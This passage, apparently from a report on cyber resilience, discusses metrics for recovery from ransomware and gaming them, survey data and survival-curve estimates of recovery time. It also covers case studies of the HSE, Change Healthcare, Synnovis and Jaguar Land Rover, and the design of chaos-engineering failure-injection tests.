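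Some academic work supports measuring this way. *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures* (Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues, 2025) used scores from 12 experts to rank resilience indicators for infrastructure. Functionality loss, recovery time and the minimum performance level after a disturbance were among the most effective. Lost service-days combine the first two. The experts scored indicators on criteria such as cost, data availability and ease of use, so the ranking is evidence that these indicators are practical, but not that they predict a real recovery well.

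### How people can game each metric

Each of these numbers can improve without the recovery improving, even when everyone reports honestly. A tired team that has just got its servers running may believe it has restored the service when people still can't use it.

| Metric | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to minimum viable service | Declare systems "restored" when the servers start, before customers get anything | Stop the clock on evidence from users, and fix the minimum before the test |
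| Time to full service | Lower the definition of normal, or leave out customers who gave up and went elsewhere | Use a baseline from before the test and count the backlog |
| Time to trusted rebuild | Skip checks, or call a cleaned-up server "rebuilt" | Have an outsider inspect the software sources and a sample of machines |
| Share of data recovered | Count files that nobody can open, or pad the total with old archives | Look for planted records and report the result by age of data |
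| Days in isolation or by hand | Leave a supplier's remote link open, or stock up and roster the best staff beforehand | Monitor network traffic and start without warning, with ordinary stocks and staff |
| Restoration throughput | Restore the small, easy sites first and quote the early rate | Report the time to the last site and the number of people each site serves |
| Lost service-days | Average over a large area, so that one town's total loss nearly disappears | Report the worst-served group separately |

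Using several metrics together also makes cheating harder, because a trick that improves one often worsens another. For example, a team that reconnects machines without checking them will shorten its time to full service, but an honest inspector won't be able to record a trusted rebuild.

### The presidential advisers' indicators

PCAST wanted organisations to report numbers like these before an attack. It complained that companies go through hundreds of assessments and certifications, and that too many of the metrics are backward-looking. It proposed a short list of leading indicators, measures meant to warn of future trouble, and hoped that boards would use them much as investors use standardised financial statements.

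Three of the ten candidates are close to the metrics above. Hard-restart recovery time, which is the time to rebuild a system from scratch rather than restore it from backup, is the closest to time to trusted rebuild. Measuring it should reveal circular dependencies. For example, staff may need the directory to open the password store, and a password from the store to rebuild the directory. The second candidate is how well a service works without the internet. The third is how far staff can maintain a minimum service by hand after losing automation, and how often they practise. PCAST suggested stress tests of at least 24 hours each for the loss of the internet and the loss of control systems. A day is long enough to find a login that depends on the internet, but probably too short for a service to run out of chemicals or for its staff to become exhausted.

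The other seven cover the average damage from single points of failure, including knock-on failures, and how much of a system's security rests on a single control. They also cover software that engineers can reliably rebuild, the share of running costs spent on preventive maintenance, the completeness of the inventory, how many systems have been through an extreme adversarial test, and suppliers whose failure would hurt a whole sector. These could help explain a slow recovery, but none of them measures recovery time.

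PCAST expected the indicators to go stale as systems change, so it wanted each figure to show when it was last assessed. It did not want regulators to set target values. Organisations would report voluntarily to the federal agency for their sector, which would publish only totals. This was meant to make honest reporting easier, but the public would not have been able to tell which hospital or water company was weak.

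The advisers asked CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to work with NIST to turn the candidates into a standard top ten. There is no sign that either agency did so, although they may have used some of them without credit. CISA's more recent advice that operators should plan for unreliable telecoms partly overlaps with the candidates. CISA has also lost staff and budget, and CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, from a group that follows up the work of a congressional commission on cyber policy, called for the government to restore both. An organisation can still use the indicators on its own, and hard-restart recovery time is the one most worth measuring.

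### Should measurement move upstream?

*Why leaders must transform cyber resilience measurement*, an opinion article published on the World Economic Forum's website in April 2026, argues that recovery gets too much weight. It says organisations should first measure preparedness, meaning their ability to make disruption less likely and less damaging, and only then measure recovery. It recommends replacing occasional questionnaires with continuous monitoring, self-assessment with observable evidence, and compliance scores with findings that lead to repairs. It also recommends covering suppliers as well as the organisation itself.

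The argument has strengths. Recovery tests are rare, and each covers one scenario, while an organisation's weaknesses change as it adds suppliers and updates software. A slow recovery also reveals those weaknesses late. The cost argument is weaker. The article compares the cost of preparation with the $200–300 million that the shipping company Maersk estimated it lost to the NotPetya attack. But organisations pay for preparation every year and for recovery only if someone attacks them, so the comparison should account for the probability of an attack. The article also cites IBM's finding that faster identification and containment reduce losses, but both happen after the attacker is in.

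The main problem with a preparedness score is that it is a prediction, which someone has to check. In *Why cyber resilience must be measured, not assumed*, Paine and Rohland treat resilience as an outcome, namely how far an organisation can limit the effect of a serious incident on its main goals. They warn that weaknesses nobody measures can stay hidden until a major incident. They prefer indicators to fixed metrics, partly to avoid unhelpful comparisons between organisations. But if resilience is an outcome, an indicator is useful only to the extent that it correlates with better outcomes.

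A good preparedness score could mislead. The British Library's quick response to the first suspicious activity would have scored well, but it did not stop the attack. External scans, which the April article recommends, can detect an exposed server but not whether staff can rebuild the directory. Practical tests do reveal such problems. According to the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025*, financial firms that tested on replicas of their systems and on live systems found firewall dependencies and network settings that they might otherwise have discovered only in a real incident.

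To check a score, a regulator could rate a group of similar organisations, run the same failure injection at each, and see whether those with higher scores lose fewer service-days. It would need a fair number of organisations, because with only ten, even a rank correlation of 0.6 between score and result could be luck. A single organisation can do a rougher version by comparing its own tests over time. If its score has risen for two years but its lost service-days in the same test have not fallen, the score is measuring something other than recovery.

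Part of the disagreement is about words. A rebuild time from a test is both an outcome of that test and a leading indicator for the next attack, which is why PCAST could put hard-restart recovery time on its list. It probably makes sense to time a recovery once or twice a year and, in between, to track a few easily collected preparedness measures, such as the age of the last offline backup that staff have restored successfully. If a test goes badly and none of those measures had shown a problem, some of them should be replaced.

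## Building a baseline from real recoveries

A recovery time from a test means little unless testers can compare it with real recoveries. If a water company restores its billing system in four days in a test, its managers need to know whether real victims of ransomware usually take two days or two months. Surveys cover thousands of victims but record little about each one. Official reviews and company filings describe a few recoveries in detail, most of them unusually bad. A baseline needs both kinds of source, because the surveys show how common slow recoveries are and the detailed accounts show what made them slow.

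### The largest survey of victims

The largest current dataset is Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). In early 2026, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries for Sophos, which sells security products. All of them worked for organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous 12 months.

Among Sophos's respondents, 16% recovered fully in less than a day, 40% in one day to a week, 27% in one week to a month, 14% in one to three months and 3% in three to six months. Sophos reports the first two groups together as 55% because of rounding. The average recovery time was three weeks.

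These figures include attacks that did little damage. Attackers encrypted data at only 56% of the organisations, and most of the others stopped the attack before that point. Planners of a recovery test assume that the attack succeeded, so they need figures for the 56%, which Sophos doesn't publish separately. Up to 80% of that group could have needed more than a week to recover, because 45% of all victims took that long and all of them could have been among the 56% (45 / 56 = 80%).

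| Time since the attack | All victims still recovering | Victims with encrypted data still recovering, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 84% | 100% |
| 1 week | 45% | 80% |
| 1 month | 17% | 30% |
| 3 months | 3% | 5% |

If encryption slows recovery, as it almost certainly does, the true figure for these organisations lies between the two columns, so the share that recovered within a week could be as low as 20%, compared with 55% for all victims.

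Of the organisations whose data attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to get it back, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Some did both, and 2% got nothing back. The report doesn't compare recovery times for those who used backups and those who paid, so it can't show how much time a good backup saves.

Excluding ransoms, recovery cost a median of $375,000 and a mean of $1.7 million. The mean is much higher because 10% of victims spent more than $5 million. The median has not changed since 2025, while the mean has risen by 11%.

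Sophos doesn't split the 2026 recovery times by size or sector. The smallest organisations, with 100 to 250 employees, were less likely to stop an attack before encryption or extortion (34%, against 46% for those with more than 3,000). But size seems to matter less once recovery starts. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Enterprise 2025* (2025) found that half of larger organisations recovered within a week, compared with 53% of all organisations that year. The only sector figures relevant to recovery are for ransom payments, which 72% of local and state governments made, compared with 32% of retailers. Governments may pay more often because they can't restore their systems or because the public is waiting for services, but the survey doesn't show which.

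Recovery has become faster, mostly between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. According to SecurityBrief UK, the share of victims that recovered within a week rose from 35% to 53% over that period, and the share that needed more than a month fell from 34% to 18%. The 2026 figures, 55% and 17%, are almost the same as those for 2025. Some of the improvement came from better defence, because the share of attacks that ended in encryption fell from 70% to 50% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. If every recovery of more than a month involved encrypted data, the share of victims with encrypted data who took that long fell from 49% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. On that assumption, recovery improved for these victims, but proportionally less than for victims overall.

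### Who is missing from the survey

Sophos has a commercial interest in the subject, since its recommendations include buying the kind of services it sells. This probably has less effect on the recovery times it reports, because reporting that victims are recovering faster doesn't obviously help sales.

A bigger problem is that managers answered from memory and the published question doesn't define "fully recover". A month after its attack, the HSE had about half of its applications working, and restoring the rest took more than three more months. A manager could honestly have given either date as the point of recovery. People may also remember their recoveries as quicker than they were. Surveys that compare managers' confidence with their results can help to measure this error.

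The survey misses organisations that went out of business, since they no longer have IT managers to interview. It also excludes the largest organisations. The HSE and the bodies it funds, for example, employ more than 130,000 people, 26 times the survey's upper limit. Operators of a country's essential services are often too big for the survey, and many small clinics and water companies are too small.

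The survey also measures long recoveries poorly. It covers attacks in the previous 12 months, so an organisation attacked two weeks before its interview couldn't yet have spent longer than two weeks recovering. The published answers stop at six months and have no category for "still recovering", so none of them would fit the British Library, which was still restoring systems more than two years after its attack.

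Finally, Sophos collected the answers before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The answers describe recovery from attacks that mostly began with a malicious email, a phishing message or a stolen password.

### How to count unfinished recoveries

When a study of recovery times ends, some victims will still be down. Leaving them out because they have no recovery time yet removes the slowest cases.

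Suppose attackers hit ten organisations on the same day. Seven recover after 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 10 and 14 days, and three are still down on day 30, when the researcher stops counting. The average for the seven is 47 ÷ 7 = 6.7 days. The other three have each been down for at least 30 days, so the average for all ten is at least (47 + 90) ÷ 10 = 13.7 days. Leaving out the unfinished recoveries cuts the average by more than half.

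The average can only be stated as a minimum, because nobody knows when the three will recover. A survival curve avoids this problem by showing the share of victims still down at each point in time. Medical researchers use such curves in trials where some patients are still alive at the end.

| Day | Victims who recover that day | Share still down afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 80% |
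| 5 | 1 | 70% |
| 7 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 14 | 1 | 30% |
| 30 (count ends) | 0 | 30% |

The curve stops at day 30, with 30% of victims still down. The area under it is 13.7 days, the average time a victim was down in the first month. This equals the average lost service-days per victim if each service is either fully working or not working at all.

In practice, attacks happen on different dates, so the researcher will have followed some victims for longer than others. The usual method for this is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

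S(t) = Π (1 − d ÷ n)

S(t) is the share still down after day t. For each day up to t on which anyone recovers, d is the number who recover and n is the number known to be still down just before. Π means the results for those days are multiplied together. Suppose one of the three victims still down when the count ends was attacked later than the others and has been down for only 8 days. It counts in n up to day 7 and then drops out. On day 10, one of the four remaining victims recovers, so the share still down falls from 50% to 50% × 3/4 = 37.5%. On day 14, one of three recovers, and the share falls to 25%. The estimate uses what is known about the late victim without requiring a guess about when it will recover.

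The method assumes that victims who drop out of the count would have recovered at about the same rate as those who remain. That is reasonable for victims of recent attacks but wrong for a company that has gone bankrupt, which should stay in the count as permanently down. Organisations that stop answering questions are harder to classify, because they may have recovered and lost interest or may be in serious trouble. Researchers can calculate the recovery curve twice, once assuming these organisations recovered and once assuming they did not, and publish both results.

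### Why the slow tail matters more than the median

In the example, the median recovery time is 7 days whether the researcher counts all ten victims or only the seven that recovered. It stays at 7 days whether the other three take 31 days to recover or 300, although the average would be 95 days in the second case. A planner who knew only the median could not tell which had happened.

Most of the harm comes from slow recoveries. The three victims that had not recovered by day 30 account for 90 of the 137 days lost by then, or about two thirds. In the Sophos data, the slowest 17% of victims would also account for about two thirds of the days lost if every victim took the midpoint of the range it reported (18 days for a range of a week to a month, for example). The average would then be 19 days, close to the three weeks that Sophos reports.

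Slow recoveries also tie up incident responders, which delays help for other victims. For a country that expects many victims at once, the share still down after a month is therefore more useful than the median recovery time. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), 16% of British victims took between one and six months to recover, up from 13% a year earlier, although more than half recovered within a week.

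### Four long recoveries

The four recoveries below involved services that many other organisations depended on. They have good public records because they were so disruptive, so they can't show how common long recoveries are. Days are counted from the attack, or from its discovery where the exact date isn't public.

| Victim | Planned or forecast time | Partial service | Full service | What took longest |
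|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Service Executive, Ireland, 2021 | No plan for an attack of this kind | 31 days: half of applications | 130 days: 99% of applications | Decrypting, cleaning and checking machines |
| Change Healthcare, US, 2024 | On day 15, forecast medical claims from day 26 | 15 days: pharmacy claims | About 9 months | Rebuilding the platform from scratch |
| Synnovis, London, 2024 | On day 52, forecast blood transfusion by early autumn | About 8 weeks: routine tests start to return | More than 108 days | Rebuilding laboratory IT, with transfusion among the last |
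| Jaguar Land Rover, UK, 2025 | 9 days, then 24, then 31 | 38 days: first production | 75 days | Restarting shared systems, then raising output |

#### Ireland's health service

The HSE received a working decryption key a week after the attack. The Comptroller and Auditor General records that the HSE's contractor, Mandiant, took the attackers' tool apart and built a new one from it. Staff, with help from the Defence Forces, still had to load the new tool onto every device on the network before anyone could use it.

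Hospitals with signs of the attackers' activity returned to service in three stages, which the HSE called gateways. At the first, a hospital could use its internal systems without the internet. At the second, it could use a few specific internet services, and at the third it resumed normal operation. Mandiant had to check that a hospital's systems were clear of the attackers before reconnecting them. The hospitals passed through the gateways between mid-May and 10 September, day 119.

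An organisation that stops an attack before its systems are encrypted can still take a month to satisfy its partners that it is safe to reconnect. Ireland's Department of Health detected the same attackers on 13 May and stopped them before they could do widespread damage. It shut down some of its services as a precaution and restored email on 20 May, after moving it to the cloud. It did not meet the requirements for reconnecting to the government's shared IT platform until 14 June, a month after the shutdown.

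The 130 days also exclude the time staff later spent entering the paper records they had kept during the outage and checking that they were complete. If that backlog is counted, the HSE took longer than 130 days to return to full service. The HSE also reported that some data was permanently lost.

#### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare handles insurance claims and payments for hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the US. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its owner UnitedHealth, described the ransomware attack on Change to Congress on 1 May 2024. Intruders used a stolen login on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. They launched the ransomware nine days later, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres from all other systems. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom.

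Pharmacy claims were working again by 7 March, day 15. That day, UnitedHealth said it expected electronic payments to return from 15 March and medical claims from 18 March. It began to restore both on about those dates, but full recovery took much longer. On 1 May, day 70, Witty said payments were at about 86% of their earlier level, and the claims clearinghouse wasn't fully back until November.

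Recovery was slow because Change had to rebuild its systems. Witty told senators that the attack had also locked up Change's backups. Engineers replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data-centre network and core services from scratch. Hospitals and insurers then had to decide when it was safe to reconnect, and some had moved to competitors in the meantime. The 86% is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on both what Change could process and what customers were willing to send it.

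By then UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers that were short of cash. These loans kept clinics open during the technical recovery but did not speed it up.

The HSE got its decryption key for free and UnitedHealth paid a ransom, but neither recovered quickly. If a test gives the team a key on the second day, its designers should therefore not assume that the rest of the recovery will be easy.

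#### Synnovis

Synnovis runs laboratory tests for hospitals and GPs in south east London. After the attack on 3 June 2024, its laboratories could process only clinically critical tests for GPs. In the first weeks, NHS England correctly expected some IT functions to start returning within weeks and disruption to continue for months (The Independent, *Recovery from cyber attack that cancelled thousands of hospital appointments to take months*).

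NHS England's *Update on cyber incident clinical impact in south east London* (2024) reported that by 25 July, day 52, Synnovis had rebuilt substantial parts of its IT but was still testing the new systems and expected capacity to rise gradually. A week later NHS England was setting out how routine testing would return to Synnovis. By 19 September GPs in every borough had their testing back, although some steps were still manual because the electronic link between the laboratories and their users wasn't finished.

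Blood transfusion was among the last services to return. Without the IT, the two worst-hit hospital trusts couldn't match blood to patients, so they gave everyone type O, which NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* describes as safe for all. This worked, but it used up shared national stock and contributed to a shortage. The blood shortage alert was still in force after the IT had returned. A test at one hospital would probably have recorded the switch to type O as a success, because the fall in national stock isn't visible from a single hospital.

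In July, NHS England forecast that transfusion would be fully restored by early autumn. On 19 September, day 108, full restoration was still a few weeks away, and the reconnection came soon afterwards. By then the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Some of Synnovis' administrative systems were still down.

Other laboratories and hospitals took on work throughout, under what the NHS calls mutual aid. They could help because the attack hit only one supplier. In the severe scenario, with 40 organisations down at once, nearby organisations might need help themselves.

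#### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) began on 31 August 2025. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) records that the company shut down its systems in response, which stopped production. JLR's public statements don't mention encryption, so the shutdown may account for more of the outage's length than anything the attackers destroyed.

JLR repeatedly pushed back its restart date. *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack disruption continues* (Leggett, 2025) reported that JLR had told factory staff to stay away until 9 September. *Sections of digital estate up and running, recovery program underway* (Nakhwa, 2025) reported that JLR later extended the pause to 24 September and then to 1 October. JLR announced the 1 October date on 23 September, after three weeks of recovery work, but production restarted a week after that date, on 8 October.

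JLR restored its business systems before its factories. By 25 September it had more capacity for processing invoices and was bringing its parts warehouse back to full operation, so dealers could repair customers' cars. The factories followed in the order cars are made. JLR (2025) announced that engine and battery plants would start first, along with metal pressing, the body and paint shops and the centre that supplies parts to its factories. Assembly lines in Slovakia and Solihull came next, and JLR had not yet set a date for the Halewood plant.

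The slowest step before production restarted on 8 October was probably checking and restarting the systems that all the factories share, though this is an inference because JLR hasn't published a technical review. Production was back to normal by 14 November, day 75, so raising output after the restart took 37 days, about half of the total. If output rose steadily over those weeks, JLR lost about 56.5 days of normal production, 38 before the restart and 18.5 after it.

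Suppliers were a possible obstacle at this stage because they had gone weeks without orders. JLR first paid them manually, then set up a scheme to pay some of them upfront. It put its direct cyber costs for the quarter to September at £196 million. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a UK body that grades cyber events, estimated that the economy lost £1.9 billion in total and that more than 5,000 UK organisations were affected, according to BusinessCloud.

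The centre's model assumed that production would not fully recover until early January, about seven weeks later than it did. That date was a better estimate of when supply to customers would recover, because cars still had to reach dealers around the world. JLR (2026) reported that its sales to dealers in the last three months of 2025 were 43.3% lower than a year earlier, partly because of the planned end of older Jaguar models.

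### Typical, bad and worst-case values

These values are for an organisation where the attack succeeded. They are estimates from little data, and planners should replace them when they have better figures for their own sector.

| Case | Partial service | Full service | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3 days | 2 weeks | Full: Sophos survey. Partial: judgement |
| Bad | 5 weeks | 11 weeks | JLR, and the HSE for partial service |
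| Worst | 8 weeks | 9 months or more; some systems and data never return | Synnovis for partial service, Change Healthcare for full |

The typical value of two weeks is between the two limits worked out above. If encryption made no difference, the median victim would be back within a week. If the fastest 44% of victims all escaped encryption, then 20% of the others were back within a week and 70% within a month, which puts their median at about three weeks. The three days for partial service is a guess, because the survey didn't ask about it.

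By the same kind of interpolation, roughly one in ten victims with encrypted data takes longer than 11 weeks to recover, so the bad case is not especially rare. There is no reliable estimate of how often the worst case occurs, and recovery can take even longer than that, as the British Library's shows.

All the values could be too low for an attack on many organisations at once. The HSE had help from the Defence Forces, JLR from the National Cyber Security Centre, and Synnovis from neighbouring laboratories, and none had to wait behind 39 other victims for it. The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage hit many organisations at once, but a faulty update caused it, so nobody had to search for an intruder before restarting.

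A planner can use the typical value to check a test result. If a test suggests full recovery in two days, either the organisation is much better prepared than most victims or the test left something out. The most likely omissions are the search for the intruder, the checks that partners demand before reconnecting, and the backlog. For an organisation that depends on shared systems, it would be reasonable to add a month for reconnecting to them, as in the Irish Department of Health's case.

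The bad value, five weeks, is more useful for deciding how long staff must be able to run the minimum service by hand. This is far longer than most exercises assume, and the shift rota, paper forms and spare equipment must all last the full five weeks. The worst value should determine the organisation's reserves. UnitedHealth and JLR both had to pay large sums to keep other organisations solvent while their own systems were down, so a plan for nine months of disruption should include enough money to pay critical suppliers without the usual payment system.

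## Designing and running a failure injection test

Netflix runs its video service on thousands of servers in Amazon's cloud, where something is nearly always failing. To make its engineers prepare for this, the company wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program ran only during working hours, so that engineers could respond quickly, and that they came to design every service to survive the loss of a server.

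Netflix then practised a larger failure, the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud, in an exercise called Chaos Kong that it ran about once a month. Netflix couldn't switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers simulated the loss by sending that region's users to the others. The exercise showed whether the remaining regions could carry the load, but it didn't test restoring a lost region.

An online statement, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, sets out the method behind these exercises in four steps. Testers define a steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. They predict that it will continue in both a control group and an experimental group, introduce a realistic fault, and then try to disprove the prediction by looking for a difference between the groups. The statement favours experiments on live systems and advises testers to keep the "blast radius" small,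 meaning the harm a test can do if it goes wrong. The 2017 article did not yet list limiting the blast radius among its principles.

Security staff adapted the method a few years later. According to O'Reilly's *Aaron Rinehart* (2019), a conference biography, Rinehart pioneered this at UnitedHealth Group and released ChaoSlingr, one of the first open-source tools for it. Many security tests use a "red team", whose members attack an organisation with its permission, using real attackers' techniques. According to O'Reilly's summary of a talk by Rinehart, chaos engineering instead confronts staff with unexpected conditions, such as a wrong setting or a user's mistake. This suits recovery tests, because a tester can take away the login directory without knowing how an attacker would have reached it. But such a test doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

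### The procedure

Testers start by defining normal service by what users receive. Netflix counts how many people start a video each second, a figure that follows a regular daily pattern. A hospital laboratory could count the urgent results that reach the wards each hour. Counting successes works better than counting errors. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) found that a single faulty device that failed repeatedly could raise the error count of a whole test group.

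The next step is to state a hypothesis with a number in it. Netflix usually predicts that users will hardly notice a fault. For example, if the service that remembers where a viewer stopped a film fails, about as many people as before should start videos. A recovery test assumes that the service has already failed, so its hypothesis is about how long the failure lasts. The hypothesis has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the laboratory will deliver its urgent results again within 24 hours" rather than "the laboratory will recover quickly". The number should come from the impact tolerance, because if the recovery team picks it, the test mostly measures how well the team can predict its own speed.

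The testers then choose a fault, which is the hardest step and has its own sections below.

Testers then limit how many users a test can harm. When Netflix tests a fault on 1% of its users, it puts another 1% in a control group and gives each group its own small copy of the affected service. For a service with 180 servers, that means two extra servers per group. Experiments running at the same time may together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. They run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, and never while engineers are moving users out of a troubled region.

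A medical laboratory can send a duplicate of each request through the system under test while the real request takes the normal route. No patient depends on the duplicate's result, whereas the laboratory couldn't reasonably disrupt testing for 1% of its patients on purpose. The drawbacks are that staff do some of the work twice and feel less pressure than in a real outage.

Before starting, the testers write down the conditions for ending the test early. AWS says its fault-injection service stops an experiment when a chosen measure crosses a threshold. The measure has to be up to date. Netflix's main monitoring data was typically five minutes old, so its engineers set up a separate feed that reported every second. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Cloud Resiliency Expert Dives Deep into Chaos Engineering and Chaos Monkey* covers a May 2026 talk by the technology writer Brien Posey, who wants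 one named person to have the power to end the test. Posey also warns that a real incident may begin during a test, and that responders can't easily tell its symptoms from the planned ones. An alert that the test doesn't explain is therefore a good reason to stop.

A recovery test is harder to stop than one of Netflix's experiments. Netflix's software only makes calls to a service fail, so the fault ends with the experiment, but a wiped disk stays wiped. Testers can instead remove the original disks, lock them away, and have the team rebuild onto new ones. They should practise putting the old disks back before the test begins. In *Chaos Engineering*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) reviewed 96 academic and practitioner sources, 27 of which described neglecting safety mechanisms, such as having an untested way to undo the fault, as a bad practice.

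The first run should take place during working hours, with everyone warned in advance. Posey advises against testing during peak demand, migrations or severe weather, so a hospital would avoid the winter flu season. Once the daytime run goes well, the team can repeat it at night with whoever is on duty.

During the run, an observer from outside the recovery team notes when each stage starts and ends. The observer also notes when people are waiting for a password, a decision or a delivery, because waiting time is often easier to cut than working time. Some faults also disable the tools that record them. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) found in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* that certain faults stopped users' devices from reporting errors, and so treated missing data as a failure. In a recovery test, an hour without a reading should likewise count as an hour without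 service.

Then the organisation repairs what failed, a step that is easy to neglect. Netflix's automated system does not rerun a failed experiment until a person has looked at the result. A hospital could give each problem an owner and a repair deadline, and mark its recovery time target as "not met" until a new test shows it has been met.

Finally, the testers repeat the test, first with the same fault, so that any change in recovery time comes mainly from the repair. Later runs can use different faults. Results go out of date as systems change, which is why Netflix automated its experiments. A full rebuild is too expensive to do every month, but most organisations could restore one component a month and rebuild a whole service once or twice a year.

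### Random faults and chosen ones

Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random, and Netflix built its systems to absorb those losses, but an attacker looks for the combination of losses that a system can't absorb.

Suppose a service has 100 components and keeps running as long as its main database, standby database or backup store works. There are 161,700 ways to choose three components out of 100, so a tester who disabled three at random every day would take about 440 years, on average, to disable those three together. An attacker with a suitable administrator account might be able to do it in an evening.

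If a test can disable any number of a system's 100 components, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Alvaro and colleagues conclude that nobody can search them all and that random search is unlikely to find failures that need several faults together. Their method starts from a success, such as a video that played, traces everything that contributed to it, and looks for a set of faults that would have blocked every way of getting that result. *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, by Alvaro and Andrus, describes a Netflix case with about 100 services where 200 experiments chosen this way found six critical bugs. *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, by Alvaro and Tymon, puts the total at Netflix at 11.

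The same reasoning applies to an attack, and a small organisation can do it on a whiteboard. Suppose an urgent blood result can reach a ward on its computer, by telephone, or on a printed slip that a porter carries. If the telephones and printers run on the hospital network, one administrator account may control all three routes, even though they look independent. An attacker who has that account can stop them all at once, so the test should disable all three. If the laboratory keeps one printer that plugs straight into the analyser, the test will show whether anyone knows how to use it.

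A program that calls a failed service sees an error, a corrupted answer or a delay. Alvaro and Tymon conjecture that injecting delays alone would expose most bugs in how programs handle ordinary faults. They may be right, but a delay can't stand in for an attack because it leaves nothing to rebuild. The sample "cyber attack" in *ChaosEater* (2025), a system that uses language models to plan and run whole chaos experiments, has the same weakness. It stops one group of containers (packaged programs) and adds a network delay of 100 milliseconds.

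Even a well-chosen component can fail in a way the testers didn't try. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system kept working. In a later incident, the service's machines were all missing from the register that other programs use to find them, a failure the experiment had not covered.

### Faults that stand in for an attack

Five faults cover most of what made the recoveries in the previous section slow. Testers can create all of them without any malicious software.

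| Fault | How to create it | What to time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the identity system | Start with no directory and no working passwords | Until staff can log in with new accounts |
| Loss or distrust of backups | Withhold the online backups, or declare every copy after a certain date suspect | Until the team has a copy it can show to be clean |
| Unavailable vendors | Forbid calls to suppliers and cut their remote links for three days | Work that stops, and how long it waits |
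| Many machines wiped at once | Give the team a batch of blank machines | Machines finished per hour, from first to last |
| Second strike midway | Declare a rebuilt machine compromised halfway through | Until the team notices, and the work it has to redo |

The first two usually belong together because, as the scenario section explained, the same accounts often control both. Untrusted backups are easier to simulate than lost ones, since testers only need to give the team a sealed envelope to open on the day, containing the date after which backups can't be trusted. Testers can also hide a harmless file that scanners recognise as malicious in one of the backups. If the team restores that backup without finding the file, their scan doesn't work.

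Vendor failure is the fault that organisations most easily leave out of a test, because vendors' engineers are so helpful during tests. In a cloud service, the vendor alone handles some of the recovery. Rotner and Yetto point out that a customer may be unable to test how a vendor's firewall switches to its spare. The test record should then list the firewall as untested, and the customer can ask the vendor for its own results.

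Restoration throughput also matters within a single organisation. If reinstalling a laptop takes 90 minutes and six technicians each handle four at a time, they finish 16 an hour, and 1,000 laptops take 62.5 hours, or nearly eight working days. The real rate may be lower, because all the laptops copy their software over the same network. Reinstalling a batch of 50 would probably be enough to see whether the rate is falling.

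The second strike tests whether the team has kept clean copies of its own work. The team must also decide, under pressure, whether to carry on or start again.

These faults carry more risk than shutting down a server. Posey warns that tests that revoke passwords or imitate ransomware can confuse responders and create real openings for attackers. Switching off security monitoring is an especially bad idea on a live network. For most organisations, an isolated copy is the right place to test all five faults.

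### Six levels of realism

Tests range from reading a plan to switching off a live service without warning. The costs below are rough judgements for one service in a mid-sized organisation.

| Level | Cost | Risk | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan review | 1–3 person-days | None | The plan names people, an order of work and the location of the copies |
| 2. Tabletop | 10–20 person-days | False confidence | People agree on who decides and what comes first |
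| 3. Restoring one component | 2–10 person-days | Low, if staff restore it beside the original | This backup works, and this component takes this long |
| 4. Full rebuild in an isolated copy | 50–200 person-days, plus equipment | Low for users; private data now exists in a second place | How long the whole service takes to rebuild after attack-like faults |
| 5. Planned failover of the live service | 20–60 person-days | Moderate; users lose the service if the standby fails | The standby can carry real demand |
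| 6. Unannounced failover | 30–80 person-days, plus staff in reserve | Highest | The people on duty can make the switch without preparation |

Level 4 gives the most useful measurement of recovery from an attack. Levels 5 and 6 are the most realistic about users and staff, but they are less realistic about the attack. In a failover, the organisation moves its users to a standby system that already works, which it may not have after an attack. An organisation could pass level 6 every month without knowing how long it would take to rebuild.

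Level 4 is also easy to get wrong, because the quickest way to build the isolated copy is to clone the live system, which would be gone after an attack. The team should start with what would survive: offline backups, installation files from vendors, printed instructions and blank machines. Building the copy is then the main part of the test. The copy must also be physically disconnected from the live network, because a restored server may try to contact the live server and send it old data.

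Basiri and colleagues at Netflix argued in 2017 that experiments should run in production even when a full copy is possible, because a test environment never reproduces everything about a live one. Owotogbe and colleagues report a similar view, that tests outside production add to live tests but don't replace them. Both are sound reasons to go beyond level 4, but a failed Netflix experiment keeps some people from watching a film for a few minutes, while a failed test elsewhere could injure a hospital's patients or people near a plant whose controllers behave unexpectedly. For services like these, it makes sense to run level 4 until it goes well, then try level 5 at a quiet time with the old system ready to take over again. Level 6 should wait until level 5 has worked more than once.

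Organisations with little money could skip level 2 rather than level 3, because restoring one component costs less than a good tabletop and produces a measured recovery time. Rotner and Yetto also recommend starting with a single component outside the live environment. The directory is the best first choice because so much else depends on it.

### A worked example: the hospital laboratory

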